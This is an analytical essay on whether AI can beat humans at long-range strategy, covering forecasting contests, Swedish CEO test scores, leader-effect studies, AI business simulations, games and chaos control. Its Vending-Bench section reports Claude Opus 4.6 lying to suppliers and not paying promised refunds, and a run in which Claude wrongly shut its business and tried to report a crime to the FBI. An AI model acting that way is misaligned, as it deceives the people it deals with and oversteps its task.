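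ForecastBench and Metaculus both mix geopolitics with subjects such as sport, finance and the climate, so none of the contests matches the prediction exactly. In July, Astral Codex Ten guessed that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better at everything else. The spring contest weakly supports this, since the bots scored 3.5 on numerical questions but −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on multiple-choice ones. AI may therefore still be a little behind on geopolitics.

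Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows the humans only "simple automated tools". De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the professionals at Metaculus did this, the bots tied with people who had much better tools than the prediction allows, and the bots might already beat a team without those tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor also did not say how large a lead would count as meaningful. One reasonable standard is the superforecasters' own lead over the general public, which was 0.025 in 2024 and was enough to make them famous. If AI keeps improving by 0.015 a year, as it did up to October 2025, its lead over the superforecasters will reach 0.025 by early 2028.

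## Do more intelligent people make better leaders?

Forecasting contests can't show how much a leader would gain from forecasting better. Barak and Edelman use the test scores of human leaders to argue that the gain would be small. The Swedish army used to test nearly every man at about the age of 18. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and his colleagues matched the results to the men's later occupations. Scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

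| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
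| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The chief executives and politicians, who make the longest-term decisions, earn more than the doctors and lawyers but have lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to running a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean. They add that companies, given how much they pay chief executives, would presumably hire cleverer ones if that helped.

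The contrast in the table depends mostly on the doctors, and medical schools choose their students largely by grades. Heads of large companies score almost the same as lawyers and judges. Scores also rise with the size of the company, and members of parliament score higher than mayors. If intelligence mattered less for long-range decisions, we might expect the opposite, because the head of a large company presumably makes more of them than the head of a small one.

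The army's scale could not have shown an average three standard deviations above the mean, because everyone in the top 4% gets a 9, which counts as only two standard deviations. But the leaders' averages are too far below 9 for this limit to explain the result.

Dal Bó and his colleagues emphasized that Swedish politicians were on average cleverer than both the people they represented and their own siblings.

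### Ability, pay and company size

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) uses the same army tests to study chief executives in more detail. Its data cover 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The data include each man's cognitive scores, his height, and a psychologist's rating of qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

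The median head of a large company (one with assets above $1.3 billion) had a higher cognitive score than 83% of men and a higher psychologist's rating than 92%. He was also taller than 74%. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted who would become a chief executive. The psychologist's rating got 58% of the weight, the cognitive score 31% and height 12%. The median head of a large company scored higher on this combined measure than 95% of men.

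Chief executives with better traits ran larger companies and earned more, but the three traits together explained only about 7% of the variation in company size and 9% in pay. Of two chief executives picked at random, the one with the better traits would run the larger company a little under 60% of the time. More than 60,000 men had better traits than the median head of a large company, and about 18,000 of them worked in management, so companies had many such candidates to choose from.

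Barak guessed in a comment on his essay that going from two to three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence helps a chief executive less than it helps a mathematician. The Swedish pay data show no levelling off. Adams and colleagues divided the top cognitive scores into four groups, each about 1% of the population, and compared the pay of executives at companies of similar size. The logarithm of pay still rose with ability in roughly a straight line. This is some evidence against diminishing returns among people, but the data reach only to about the top 1%. Pay also reflects what a company believes an executive is worth, which may not match the executive's achievements.

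Adams and colleagues therefore also followed 1,683 executives who had run at least two companies, and estimated how each one's presence changed five company policies, such as borrowing and acquisitions, and one measure of profitability. The three traits explained only 1.5% to 3.1% of the differences between executives. Companies had slightly lower profits under cleverer executives, perhaps because struggling companies look for more able leaders. This could also be luck, since about one of the 18 correlations tested should look significant by chance, and only three did.

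This evidence supports Barak and Edelman better than the average scores do, because it concerns results rather than who gets the job. But the data cover only seven years, which is too short for most ten-year strategies to succeed or fail. Estimates of one person's effect on a company over a few years also include a lot of luck, which no trait can explain.

Heads of the largest American companies may be a more select group. Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015) quotes a study of samples totalling 1,991 chief executives between 1996 and 2014. In those samples, 37.5% to 41% had attended an elite school and so were probably in the top 1% of ability. In Sweden, only 17% of the heads of large companies were in the top 4%. Attending an elite school is a poor substitute for a test score, because rich and well-connected parents can help with both university admission and a business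 career.

### How much difference does a leader make?

A more intelligent leader can be much of an improvement only if leaders substantially affect their organizations. In 2003 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 executives who moved between large American companies. They found that executives who had borrowed heavily or bought many companies in one job tended to do so in the next, and that some executives consistently had higher profits.

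Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013) objected that boards often replace a chief executive because they already want a change, so the company would change course even if the new person had no ideas of their own. They found that after departures the board had not chosen, such as deaths and illnesses, company policies changed no more than usual.

Researchers also disagree about how much of chief executives' apparent effect on profits is luck. If profits were completely random from year to year and every chief executive served five years, some would have several good years in a row. Differences between chief executives would then appear to explain about a fifth of the variation in profits, even though none of them had any effect. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of the effect in earlier studies could be this kind of chance. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017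 that a more suitable statistical method still gave an effect much larger than chance would produce.

Morten Bennedsen and colleagues (2020) avoided both problems by studying Danish chief executives who spent time in hospital. Each company kept the same leader but had less of that person's time. Profits fell, and they did not fall in the same way when other senior managers were in hospital, so chief executives seem to matter. But a few weeks' absence can hardly reduce that year's profits by damaging a ten-year strategy, so at least part of a chief executive's value must come from short-term work. That makes it harder to treat "chief executive" as a long-horizon occupation, as Barak and Edelman do.

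For countries, the best-known evidence comes from Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005). They studied 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so an unusually large change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises annual economic growth by 1.5 percentage points, which would make the economy about 16% larger after ten years. They found a strong effect in autocracies but could not detect one in democracies.

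Jones and Olken's study shows that it can matter a great deal who rules a country, especially if nobody can overrule them. But they did not measure intelligence, so the study doesn't show that a cleverer ruler would do better. A leader can do a lot of good or harm for other reasons. China's economy grew much faster after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but his successors didn't need exceptional foresight to abandon policies that had already failed.

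### Why average scores reveal so little

Several commenters on Barak and Edelman's essay argued that leaders' average intelligence scores would be modest even if intelligence were always an advantage. One pointed out that if a job requires several qualities, people chosen for all of them will average lower on each than people chosen for that quality alone.

Suppose a company chooses its chief executive from 1,000 candidates, and performance is the sum of four independent traits: intelligence, charisma, stamina and experience. If each trait has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of √4 = 2. The best candidate's total will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, or 6.5, which is only about 1.6 per trait. If 16 traits mattered equally, the best candidate would average 0.8 on each, close to the figure for the heads of Sweden's larger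 companies.

In this example, each extra standard deviation of intelligence adds a full point to performance, however clever the candidate already is. The company still doesn't hire the cleverest candidate, because that person is probably about average in everything else. With four traits, the cleverest of the 1,000 would have a total score of about 3.2, half the winner's.

The selection argument shows that modest average scores are compatible with constant returns to intelligence. But it can explain the Swedish scores only if intelligence is a small part of what companies look for. If 16 traits matter equally, intelligence accounts for only a sixteenth of the variation in performance.

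Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher known for his work on training AI with human feedback, called the inference from test scores the weakest point of the essay. He gave four reasons why the scores reveal almost nothing about the value of intelligence:

- Competent chief executives are quite clever, even if few are at the extreme.
- There are many kinds of cognitive ability, and they are only modestly correlated, so the people with the best test scores will often not be the best at whatever a chief executive needs.
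- Performance also depends on a huge amount of practical experience.
- Companies do not always choose the person who would do the job best.

Christiano thought that chief executives' high pay, above-average intelligence and ability to move between companies were, if anything, evidence that their cognitive ability matters a lot. The Swedish data weaken the point about pay. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the three traits the army measured at 18. Most of the pay gap therefore comes from something other than those traits.

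His last reason is stronger, and Barak and Edelman's own examples support it. They note that Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple but failed at NeXT, and that people still disagree about whether Jack Welch succeeded at General Electric. If chief executives are so hard to judge even afterwards, companies may never learn whether more intelligent ones do better. Offering high pay would then not guarantee that companies hire the right people.

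Edelman, speaking only for himself, agreed that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article". He added that even if greater intelligence would make chief executives perform better, advice from short-term AI might provide the same benefit.

Vanessa Kosoy objected to the inference, arguing that business acumen and military genius obviously exist, even if IQ tests stop measuring them beyond some point. Barak defended it, accepting that some leaders are more talented than others but arguing that the best ones also suited their circumstances. Historians usually rank Abraham Lincoln as the best American president, yet he might not have handled the Cold War or the 1970s energy crisis as well. Kosoy answered that one could say the same of a mathematician who proves one brilliant theorem and gets nowhere with another problem, so success can depend on circumstances even in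 fields where talent clearly matters.

Elsewhere in the comments, Barak wrote that voters usually choose presidents by how well the candidates seem to share their interests, not by their cognitive abilities. This is plausible, but it undermines his use of the politicians' scores, because the scores of people who weren't elected for their intelligence can't show whether more of it would help them govern.

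### Beyond the human range

Even perfect data on human leaders would cover only a narrow range of ability. Differences in leg strength may explain little about who wins a professional cycling race, because all the riders are strong, but a motorcycle would beat them all. One commenter similarly argued that the best and worst human planners may be so close in ability, compared with what is possible, that luck and other traits decide who succeeds.

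The critics' argument doesn't require a jump in performance beyond the human range, so Barak's reply that nothing points to one doesn't refute it. If every extra step in intelligence adds the same small amount to performance, enough steps will outweigh everything else. In the example with four traits, a candidate ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and average in the rest would total 10 and beat the winner's 6.5. With 16 traits, the winner's total would be 13, so the same candidate would lose, but one 14 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would win.

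This calculation assumes that additional intelligence keeps bringing the same benefit far beyond the range where anyone has measured it. Claim 1 implies that the benefit will shrink for long-range decisions. Data on human leaders can't show which is right, because nobody has ever been ten standard deviations more intelligent than average. Better evidence will have to come from AI systems that make strategic decisions themselves.

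## How have AI systems done when given strategic decisions?

AI systems have run shops, managed simulated companies, picked start-ups and played long games of war and diplomacy. They sometimes beat people and sometimes made mistakes that a human shopkeeper would not. They have improved much more steadily at engineering work.

### Engineering-type tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of this progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's task time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public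 models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A task time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how far ahead a model can predict. A model that completes a 27-hour programming task may finish much sooner than a person would, and most of what it needs to know is already in the code, so it has not predicted anything 27 hours ahead. A chief executive can decide in a minute to build a factory, but whether the decision was right depends on demand ten years later. If task time horizons keep doubling, AI will eventually complete projects that would take a person years, such as writing an operating system, but that wouldn't show that it could predict next year's oil price. Long projects and long-term strategies do both require an agent to keep to a plan and notice its own mistakes.

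AI does less well on real work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the research tasks its staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. These figures suggest that the agents' success rate falls to 50% on tasks that would take a person a little over two hours.

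Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have relied too much on METR's tests. An estimate based on METR's data is that the best models can complete tasks of 26.7 hours 80% of the time. In the companies' own work, the equivalent figure is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, partly because OpenAI and Google did not measure the best models in the estimate. When Naam compares like with like, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Naam says critics have also objected that some of the tasks staff hand to agents may be impossible for anyone.

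Vague instructions and unfamiliar software evidently make ordinary work much harder for AI than a well-designed test. So when an AI runs a business badly, the cause may be the messiness of real work, which also makes programming harder for AI, rather than any special difficulty with strategy.

A task can also be hard for AI even when the result is easy to check. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running finished models. An engineer can test such code soon after the agent writes it.

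Quick checks expose mistakes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results produced by an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. A strategic mistake, such as entering the wrong market, may take a company years to discover.

### Simulated companies

In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and his colleagues at Cambridge's business school asked 344 students and senior bank executives to run a simulated car company, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same job. Each round represented a year, and in each one players chose products, prices and other parts of the company's strategy. They tried to make the company as valuable as possible without being fired by a simulated board.

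GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including market share and profit, but the board dismissed it sooner than the best students. The simulation included sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand like that at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The best students could adapt because they had grown cautiously, kept their stocks low and avoided rigid contracts. GPT-4o had kept pushing for growth and profit until a shock ruined its plans. The bank executives made the same mistake, and the board also dismissed them sooner than the best students.

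The students won by preparing for trouble in general rather than by predicting better, since nobody in the game could have known when a shock would come. An AI could presumably learn to prepare in the same way. The comparison also favoured the humans in one way, because the best few of several hundred players in a game that involves luck will have been lucky as well as skilful, whereas GPT-4o's result was not selected from a similarly large group.

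*YC-Bench* (2026) repeated the idea with 12 newer models. Each started with $200,000 and had to run a simulated start-up for a year, choosing contracts and managing employees. Some clients were untrustworthy, and the payroll kept growing, so early mistakes became more and more expensive. Only three models consistently finished with more than they started with. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, finished with $1.27 million on average. Failure to spot the untrustworthy clients caused nearly half of the bankruptcies.

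All 12 models had access to the same information, and the three best made money from it. The others therefore failed because they played badly, not because the simulated world was too unpredictable.

### Simulated and real shops

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simpler test called Vending-Bench in early 2025. An AI agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each step is easy, but a run can involve thousands of them.

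Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the test. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude mistakenly treated its goods as delivered, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report a crime to the FBI. Running out of memory did not cause these breakdowns, which had no clear connection with when the model's memory filled up.

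In November 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with about $5,500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000, partly by lying to suppliers and promising customers refunds it never sent. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so both models fell far short of what the simulation allowed. Developers have released much stronger models since.

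Simulated shops test an agent's consistency over many decisions more than its foresight. Demand follows a fixed formula, and a developer can rerun the same year with a different strategy and compare the results within hours. This effectively turns a strategic decision into an engineering task, so the simulation is a poor test of Barak and Edelman's Claim 1 but useful for training an AI.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a messaging app, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

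Most of Claude's mistakes were elementary. It did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. None of these mistakes involved predicting the future, so a limit on prediction can't explain them.

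By the end of 2025, newer versions of Claude with better tools had largely stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures, such as making the agent look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic had also appointed a second AI as chief executive to stop the shopkeeper from making lenient deals, but this helped little because the second AI approved most of them. At about the same time, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in their newsroom. They persuaded it to give away almost everything, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000.

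People who want something from a strategist will look for its weaknesses, and a simulation with a fixed set of opponents can't fully reproduce this. But the office shop improved within a few months, which suggests that developers can fix many of these weaknesses.

### Picking successful ventures

AI has done better at choosing between other people's plans. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Felipe Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The projects had started after the models finished training, so the results could not have been in the training data. The models compared the projects in pairs and predicted how they would rank by money raised. The researchers gave the same task to 346 experienced managers and three investors with business degrees.

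The human rankings had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45 with the actual results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. Several AI models exceeded 0.60. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put nearly four out of five pairs in the right order. Combining its judgement with people's did not improve the result.

The correlation of 0.74 comes from only 30 projects, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87. The best of many models was probably also somewhat lucky. But several models beat all the human groups, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

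The test shows that AI can be better than experienced managers at a judgement many people would call strategic, in a field that depends heavily on public taste. But Kickstarter campaigns last only weeks, and a project that raises a lot of money may still fail as a business. Barak and Edelman would probably place such forecasts within the sweet spot.

*VCBench* (2025) tested longer-term predictions. Using 9,000 anonymous profiles of company founders, models had to pick those whose companies would later become very valuable. About 1.9% of start-ups at the earliest stage of investment succeed by this standard, and the rate is 2.9 times as high among those that leading venture-capital firms choose. Most of the nine models beat the average success rate in their own test by a larger factor than that.

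This is weaker evidence than the Kickstarter result, because the companies had already succeeded or failed. A model may recognize a famous founder from an anonymous profile, although the researchers tried to prevent this. Its training data also includes information about which industries did well in later years, which no investor could have had at the time. A fair test would have to follow today's start-ups for a decade.

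### Games with hidden information and negotiation

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to most people's idea of strategy. Seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private, make and break alliances, and then all move at once. In 2022, Meta entered an AI system called Cicero in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than twice the human average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. A language model wrote its messages, and a separate planning program predicted what the other players would do.

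Stratego is a war game in which neither player can see the rank of the other's pieces, and games can last hundreds of moves. AI took longer to master it than chess or Go. DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level in 2022, and *Superhuman AI for Stratego* (2025) describes a system that plays far better than any human and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

Hidden information, hostile opponents and long games therefore do not by themselves stop AI from outplaying people at strategy. But both systems could learn from an enormous number of finished games, many of them against copies of themselves. As Barak and Edelman pointed out about AlphaZero, nobody can replay a company or a country in this way. The rules of a game also never change, and its pieces can only do what the rules allow.

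Language models without such training have done less well. *Vox Deorum* (2025) tested two of them in 2,327 full games of Civilization V, a computer game in which players build an empire over several thousand simulated years. The models set the overall strategy, and the game's existing program carried it out. Both sides used the same program to move their armies and workers, so the games tested strategy almost by itself. The language models were competitive with the existing program but did not dominate it. The researchers used open models, not the strongest available, and gave them only simple instructions. Still, a general ability to reason about strategy gave them much less of an advantage than specialized practice gave the Stratego system.

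### Judging research

Scientists make strategic decisions when they choose what to work on. AI developers care especially about this skill because an AI that could choose well might take over much of their own research.

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of this kind of judgement. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the task is to pick the better one in each pair. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans.

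The model's 60% is only weak evidence of skill. Guessing by coin toss on the 92 pairs would do at least as well about 4% of the time, and 60% was the best score among several models, which makes a lucky result more likely. In November, Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models. Two scored close to chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models are much better at mathematics and programming than their predecessors, so progress in those fields has not obviously carried over to judging research ideas.

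The human figure also shows how uncertain the labels are. If two experts each judge 87% of the pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree 77% of the time. On the same assumptions, a model that agrees with an expert 60% of the time is right about 64% of the time. But experts trained in the same field may share prejudices, in which case 87% would overstate their accuracy. *TASTE* measures whether AI agrees with experts about which research looks promising, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have turned out best.

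OpenAI's researchers have a mixed opinion of their agents' judgement. In interviews described by The Rundown AI, they criticized it and complained of "AI slop", meaning large amounts of poor work. They said that humans came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce important ideas for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

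An AI can help produce good ideas without being a good judge of them. It can suggest a hundred, most of them bad, and leave people or experiments to find the few that work. That may explain how agents could contribute to GPT-6.2 Astra even though the finished model did so poorly on *TASTE*.

### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI has progressed rapidly on verifiable tasks. But when they asked leading AI agents to do research with no fixed answer and write it up, in a project called CRUX, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

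The result is evidence of a gap, but showing that the gap is growing would require at least two measurements. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. Reviewers also reject most of the papers that humans submit to leading AI conferences, so it would help to know how ordinary researchers would do with the same time and questions.

METR's results partly support them. In its November 2026 update, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, but its researchers did not consider any of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues report that AI is improving on hard-to-score tasks as well.

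The two findings are compatible. If AI is improving quickly at checkable tasks and slowly at open-ended ones, the gap will widen even though performance improves on both. Nobody has a common scale for the two, so it is hard to be more precise. METR can report that a model's task time horizon rose from one hour to 27, but that scale doesn't measure how much better one research proposal is than another.

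The new *TASTE* scores are the best evidence that the gap is growing, because they compare older and newer models on the same questions, but they are still weak evidence. With 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, so a modest improvement might not show up.

### Why is AI weaker at strategy?

AI could be weaker at strategic decisions because the world is unpredictable, because developers have too little feedback to train it with, or because nobody can measure success well. These explanations lead to very different expectations about the future.

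In most of the tests, AI fell short of a standard that skilled people had already reached. Any competent shopkeeper would have avoided the mistakes in Project Vend, and the best students in the car-company simulation outlasted GPT-4o through the same kinds of shocks. Experts agree with one another about research proposals much more often than AI agrees with them. If unpredictability were the main cause of AI's failures, skilled people should do no better on the same tasks. The failures are therefore poor evidence for Barak and Edelman's limit on planning, which would apply to people as well as AI.

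The successes are also poor evidence against the idea that unpredictability limits strategy. AI beat managers at forecasting which projects would raise money within weeks, and beat players at games whose outcome became known within hours or days. None of the tests required an AI to make a real decision and wait several years for the result. If unpredictability limits strategy, the limit should show only once AI stops making avoidable mistakes. AI strategists would then level off not far above the best people, however much computing power developers added.

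Scarce feedback explains the current results better. Developers have made AI good at mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning, because a computer can score each attempt automatically. As Newsroom America notes, this is harder when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. AI can get unlimited feedback in Stratego and plays it very well, but it gets hardly any on its judgments of research, which are poor.

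Feedback on strategic decisions is scarce. By a rough calculation, a developer using a standard statistical test would need about 780 decisions to reliably detect that a new training method had raised the share an AI gets right from 50% to 55%. An AI programmer can make that many attempts in an afternoon, but a company that makes four major strategic decisions a year would need about 195 years.

Unpredictability makes the shortage worse. If luck decides so much that a better strategist is right only 51% of the time, the developer needs 25 times as many decisions, or nearly 20,000. A field can therefore contain regularities that would give a forecaster an advantage but are too faint to learn from the available examples.

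If a lack of feedback is the main obstacle, AI may become much better at strategy once developers get more feedback. They can build more realistic simulations, as Andon Labs did with its vending machine, though an AI may then learn tricks that work only in the simulation. They can also learn from AI systems already in use. A developer whose AI advised 10,000 shops would see the results of 10,000 pricing strategies every year, far more than a manager sees in a career. This would help most with decisions that many businesses face, and much less with rare ones, such as whether to start a war.

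The speed of feedback also depends partly on institutions. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI may discover new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of these trials and whether regulators could work differently. Any change that produced results sooner would move some decisions from strategy towards engineering.

Poor measurement is a different problem, because more time and examples don't solve it. People still disagree about Jack Welch's record, for example, after decades of argument. When nobody can agree on what counts as success, developers have to rely on human opinions, and reinforcement learning then teaches AI to produce plans that people like. An AI trained this way might become very persuasive about strategy without getting any better at it.

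*TASTE* could also underrate an AI that judged research better than the experts do, because it would count every disagreement against the AI, even when the experts were wrong. If experts are right 87% of the time, as assumed earlier, a perfect judge would score only 87%, and could score much lower where experts share a mistaken view of their field. The low scores so far are more likely to reflect poor judgement, since the models also did badly on METR's tasks, but measuring agreement with experts can't show whether an AI has surpassed them.

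Researchers could avoid the problem by scoring judgements against results. For example, they could fund both proposals in each of the 92 pairs and see a few years later which had produced more useful work. This would be expensive, and people would still argue about what counts as useful, but it would show whether the AI or the experts had been wrong when they disagreed. Pairs in which both did no better than chance would also give a first idea of how much about the future of research is unpredictable.

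## Can an agent win without predicting far ahead?

A strategist needs long-range forecasts mainly when it has to commit to a plan long in advance. Barak and Edelman assume that strategic success usually requires such commitments, and therefore that greater intelligence helps little over periods too long for anyone to predict. But an agent may be able to adjust its plans as events unfold, or collect resources that would be useful whatever happens. It may also be so far ahead in engineering that it wins before long-range forecasts matter.

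### Controlling a chaotic system

Writers on AI often credit the mathematician John von Neumann with the remark that what we cannot predict, we shall control. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) gives a different version: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." It dates the remark to about 1950 but cites no source. The wording seems to come from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who in the 1980s was recalling a talk he had heard decades earlier, so von Neumann may have put it differently.

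The longer version also claims, more carefully, that a small push might steer an unstable process, because a small disturbance can change its course. Many unpredictable processes can't be steered. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, for example, and nudging it makes no difference.

Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong. Dubé and Després quote Dyson's view that a chaotic motion is "generally neither predictable nor controllable", because a small push only produces another chaotic motion. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) then showed how small pushes can hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern.

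Their method relies on the fact that a chaotic system keeps passing close to regular cycles. If it were exactly on one of these cycles, it would repeat the same motion forever. But the cycles are unstable, so the slightest error grows and the system wanders off. The controller takes advantage of this in six steps:

1. Watch the system and record its state each time it passes a fixed checkpoint. The controller doesn't need to know the equations.
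2. Find some of the cycles in these records and choose the one that gives the best performance.
3. Measure how errors near that cycle grow or shrink, and how far the cycle moves when a control setting changes slightly.
4. Wait until the system comes close to the cycle by itself.
5. Change the setting just enough that the next pass falls on a path leading back to the cycle.
6. Measure again at the next pass and make another small change.

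Dubé and Després demonstrate a simple version on the logistic map, a toy model of an animal population. If x is this year's population as a share of the maximum, next year's is rx(1 − x), where r is a growth rate. At r = 3.8 the population is chaotic. It could in principle stay at 0.737 forever, but any small deviation from that value grows 1.8 times larger each year, so a deviation of 0.0001 would exceed 0.1 after 12 years.

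To prevent this, the controller multiplies the error by 9.3 and adds the result to r. If the population is 0.0001 too high, r rises from 3.8 to about 3.8009, and next year's population is almost exactly on target. In a simulation, Dubé and Després held the population in five different cycles for 2,000 steps each, without changing r by more than 0.1%.

The controller predicts only one step ahead, yet the population stays predictable for as long as control lasts. Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can even be an advantage, because small changes can hold a chaotic system in any of many cycles but would hardly alter the behaviour of a stable one. But the method can only select among cycles that the system already has.

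### What control requires

The wait in the fourth step can be long. If the population visited every part of its range equally often, it would take nearly 4,000 steps on average to come within 0.0001 of the target. A controller that can change the setting less has to wait longer, because it can correct only smaller errors. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for how much longer and tested it on a system with two variables, starting from 128 random states. In that system, by their formula, a controller that can change the setting only a tenth as much has to wait about 15 times as long.

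Waiting for a system to come near the target becomes hopeless when there are many variables. If it has to come within 1% of the target on each of ten independent variables, the chance at any moment is about one in 10²⁰. Some techniques can steer a system towards the target sooner, but they too require knowledge of how it responds. Nobody has that knowledge for a society, and a controller can't learn it from history, which doesn't pass the same checkpoint thousands of times.

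The controller also has to observe and act quickly. Suppose errors double every day, and each measurement leaves an error equal to 1% of the largest error the controller can correct. If it makes a correction every day, the error never exceeds 2% of that limit, but if it waits a week, the error reaches 128% and control fails. Feedback shortens how far ahead the controller must predict, but the controller still needs a forecast that holds until the next correction.

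An AI system could react much faster than a human committee, but often the delay comes after the decision. A central bank can change interest rates in an afternoon, for example, but the change takes a year or more to have its full effect on inflation. No amount of intelligence at the central bank would make households and companies respond immediately.

Random disturbances also limit control. Ott and colleagues showed that control never fails if the disturbances are always small enough. If a large one occasionally occurs, the system leaves the cycle and behaves chaotically until it happens to come close to it again.

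Rivals are worse than random noise because they can choose when and where to push. If a rival can move the same setting just as far in the opposite direction, it can cancel every correction the agent makes. The contest then depends on who has more leverage and who reacts faster. For instance, a company that trades a commodity to hold up its price may lose to a richer competitor, even if the company understands the market better.

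The method therefore shows that an agent can control some systems without predicting them far ahead, but it doesn't show that anyone could control a country this way. Fast feedback also suits the short-term AI that Barak and Edelman expect people to have, since that AI can learn within moments whether each correction worked.

### Planning a little at a time

An agent can use feedback without holding a system in a fixed cycle. It can make a rough plan, carry out the first part, see what happened and plan again. Engineers who design automatic controllers call this receding-horizon control, because the end of the plan keeps moving forward as time passes.

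Suppose a ship takes 100 days to cross an ocean, and each day the currents push it about 20 km to one side or the other at random, so the captain can't predict them. If the captain sets a course at the start and never checks it, the pushes partly cancel, but the ship will typically end up about 200 km off course (20 × √100). If the captain finds the ship's position every day and steers back, it will arrive only about 20 km off. On a voyage of 10,000 days, the first captain would miss by about 2,000 km and the second still by about 20 km.

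Barak thinks companies should work in much the same way. In the comments under his essay with Edelman, he describes an engineer who proposes a change because it will make a website faster by a stated amount. He contrasts this with proposing a change that helps only if competitors respond in a certain way, the company then makes the right reply, and so on until it dominates the market. He expects AI to be useful for the first kind of proposal, which people can check.

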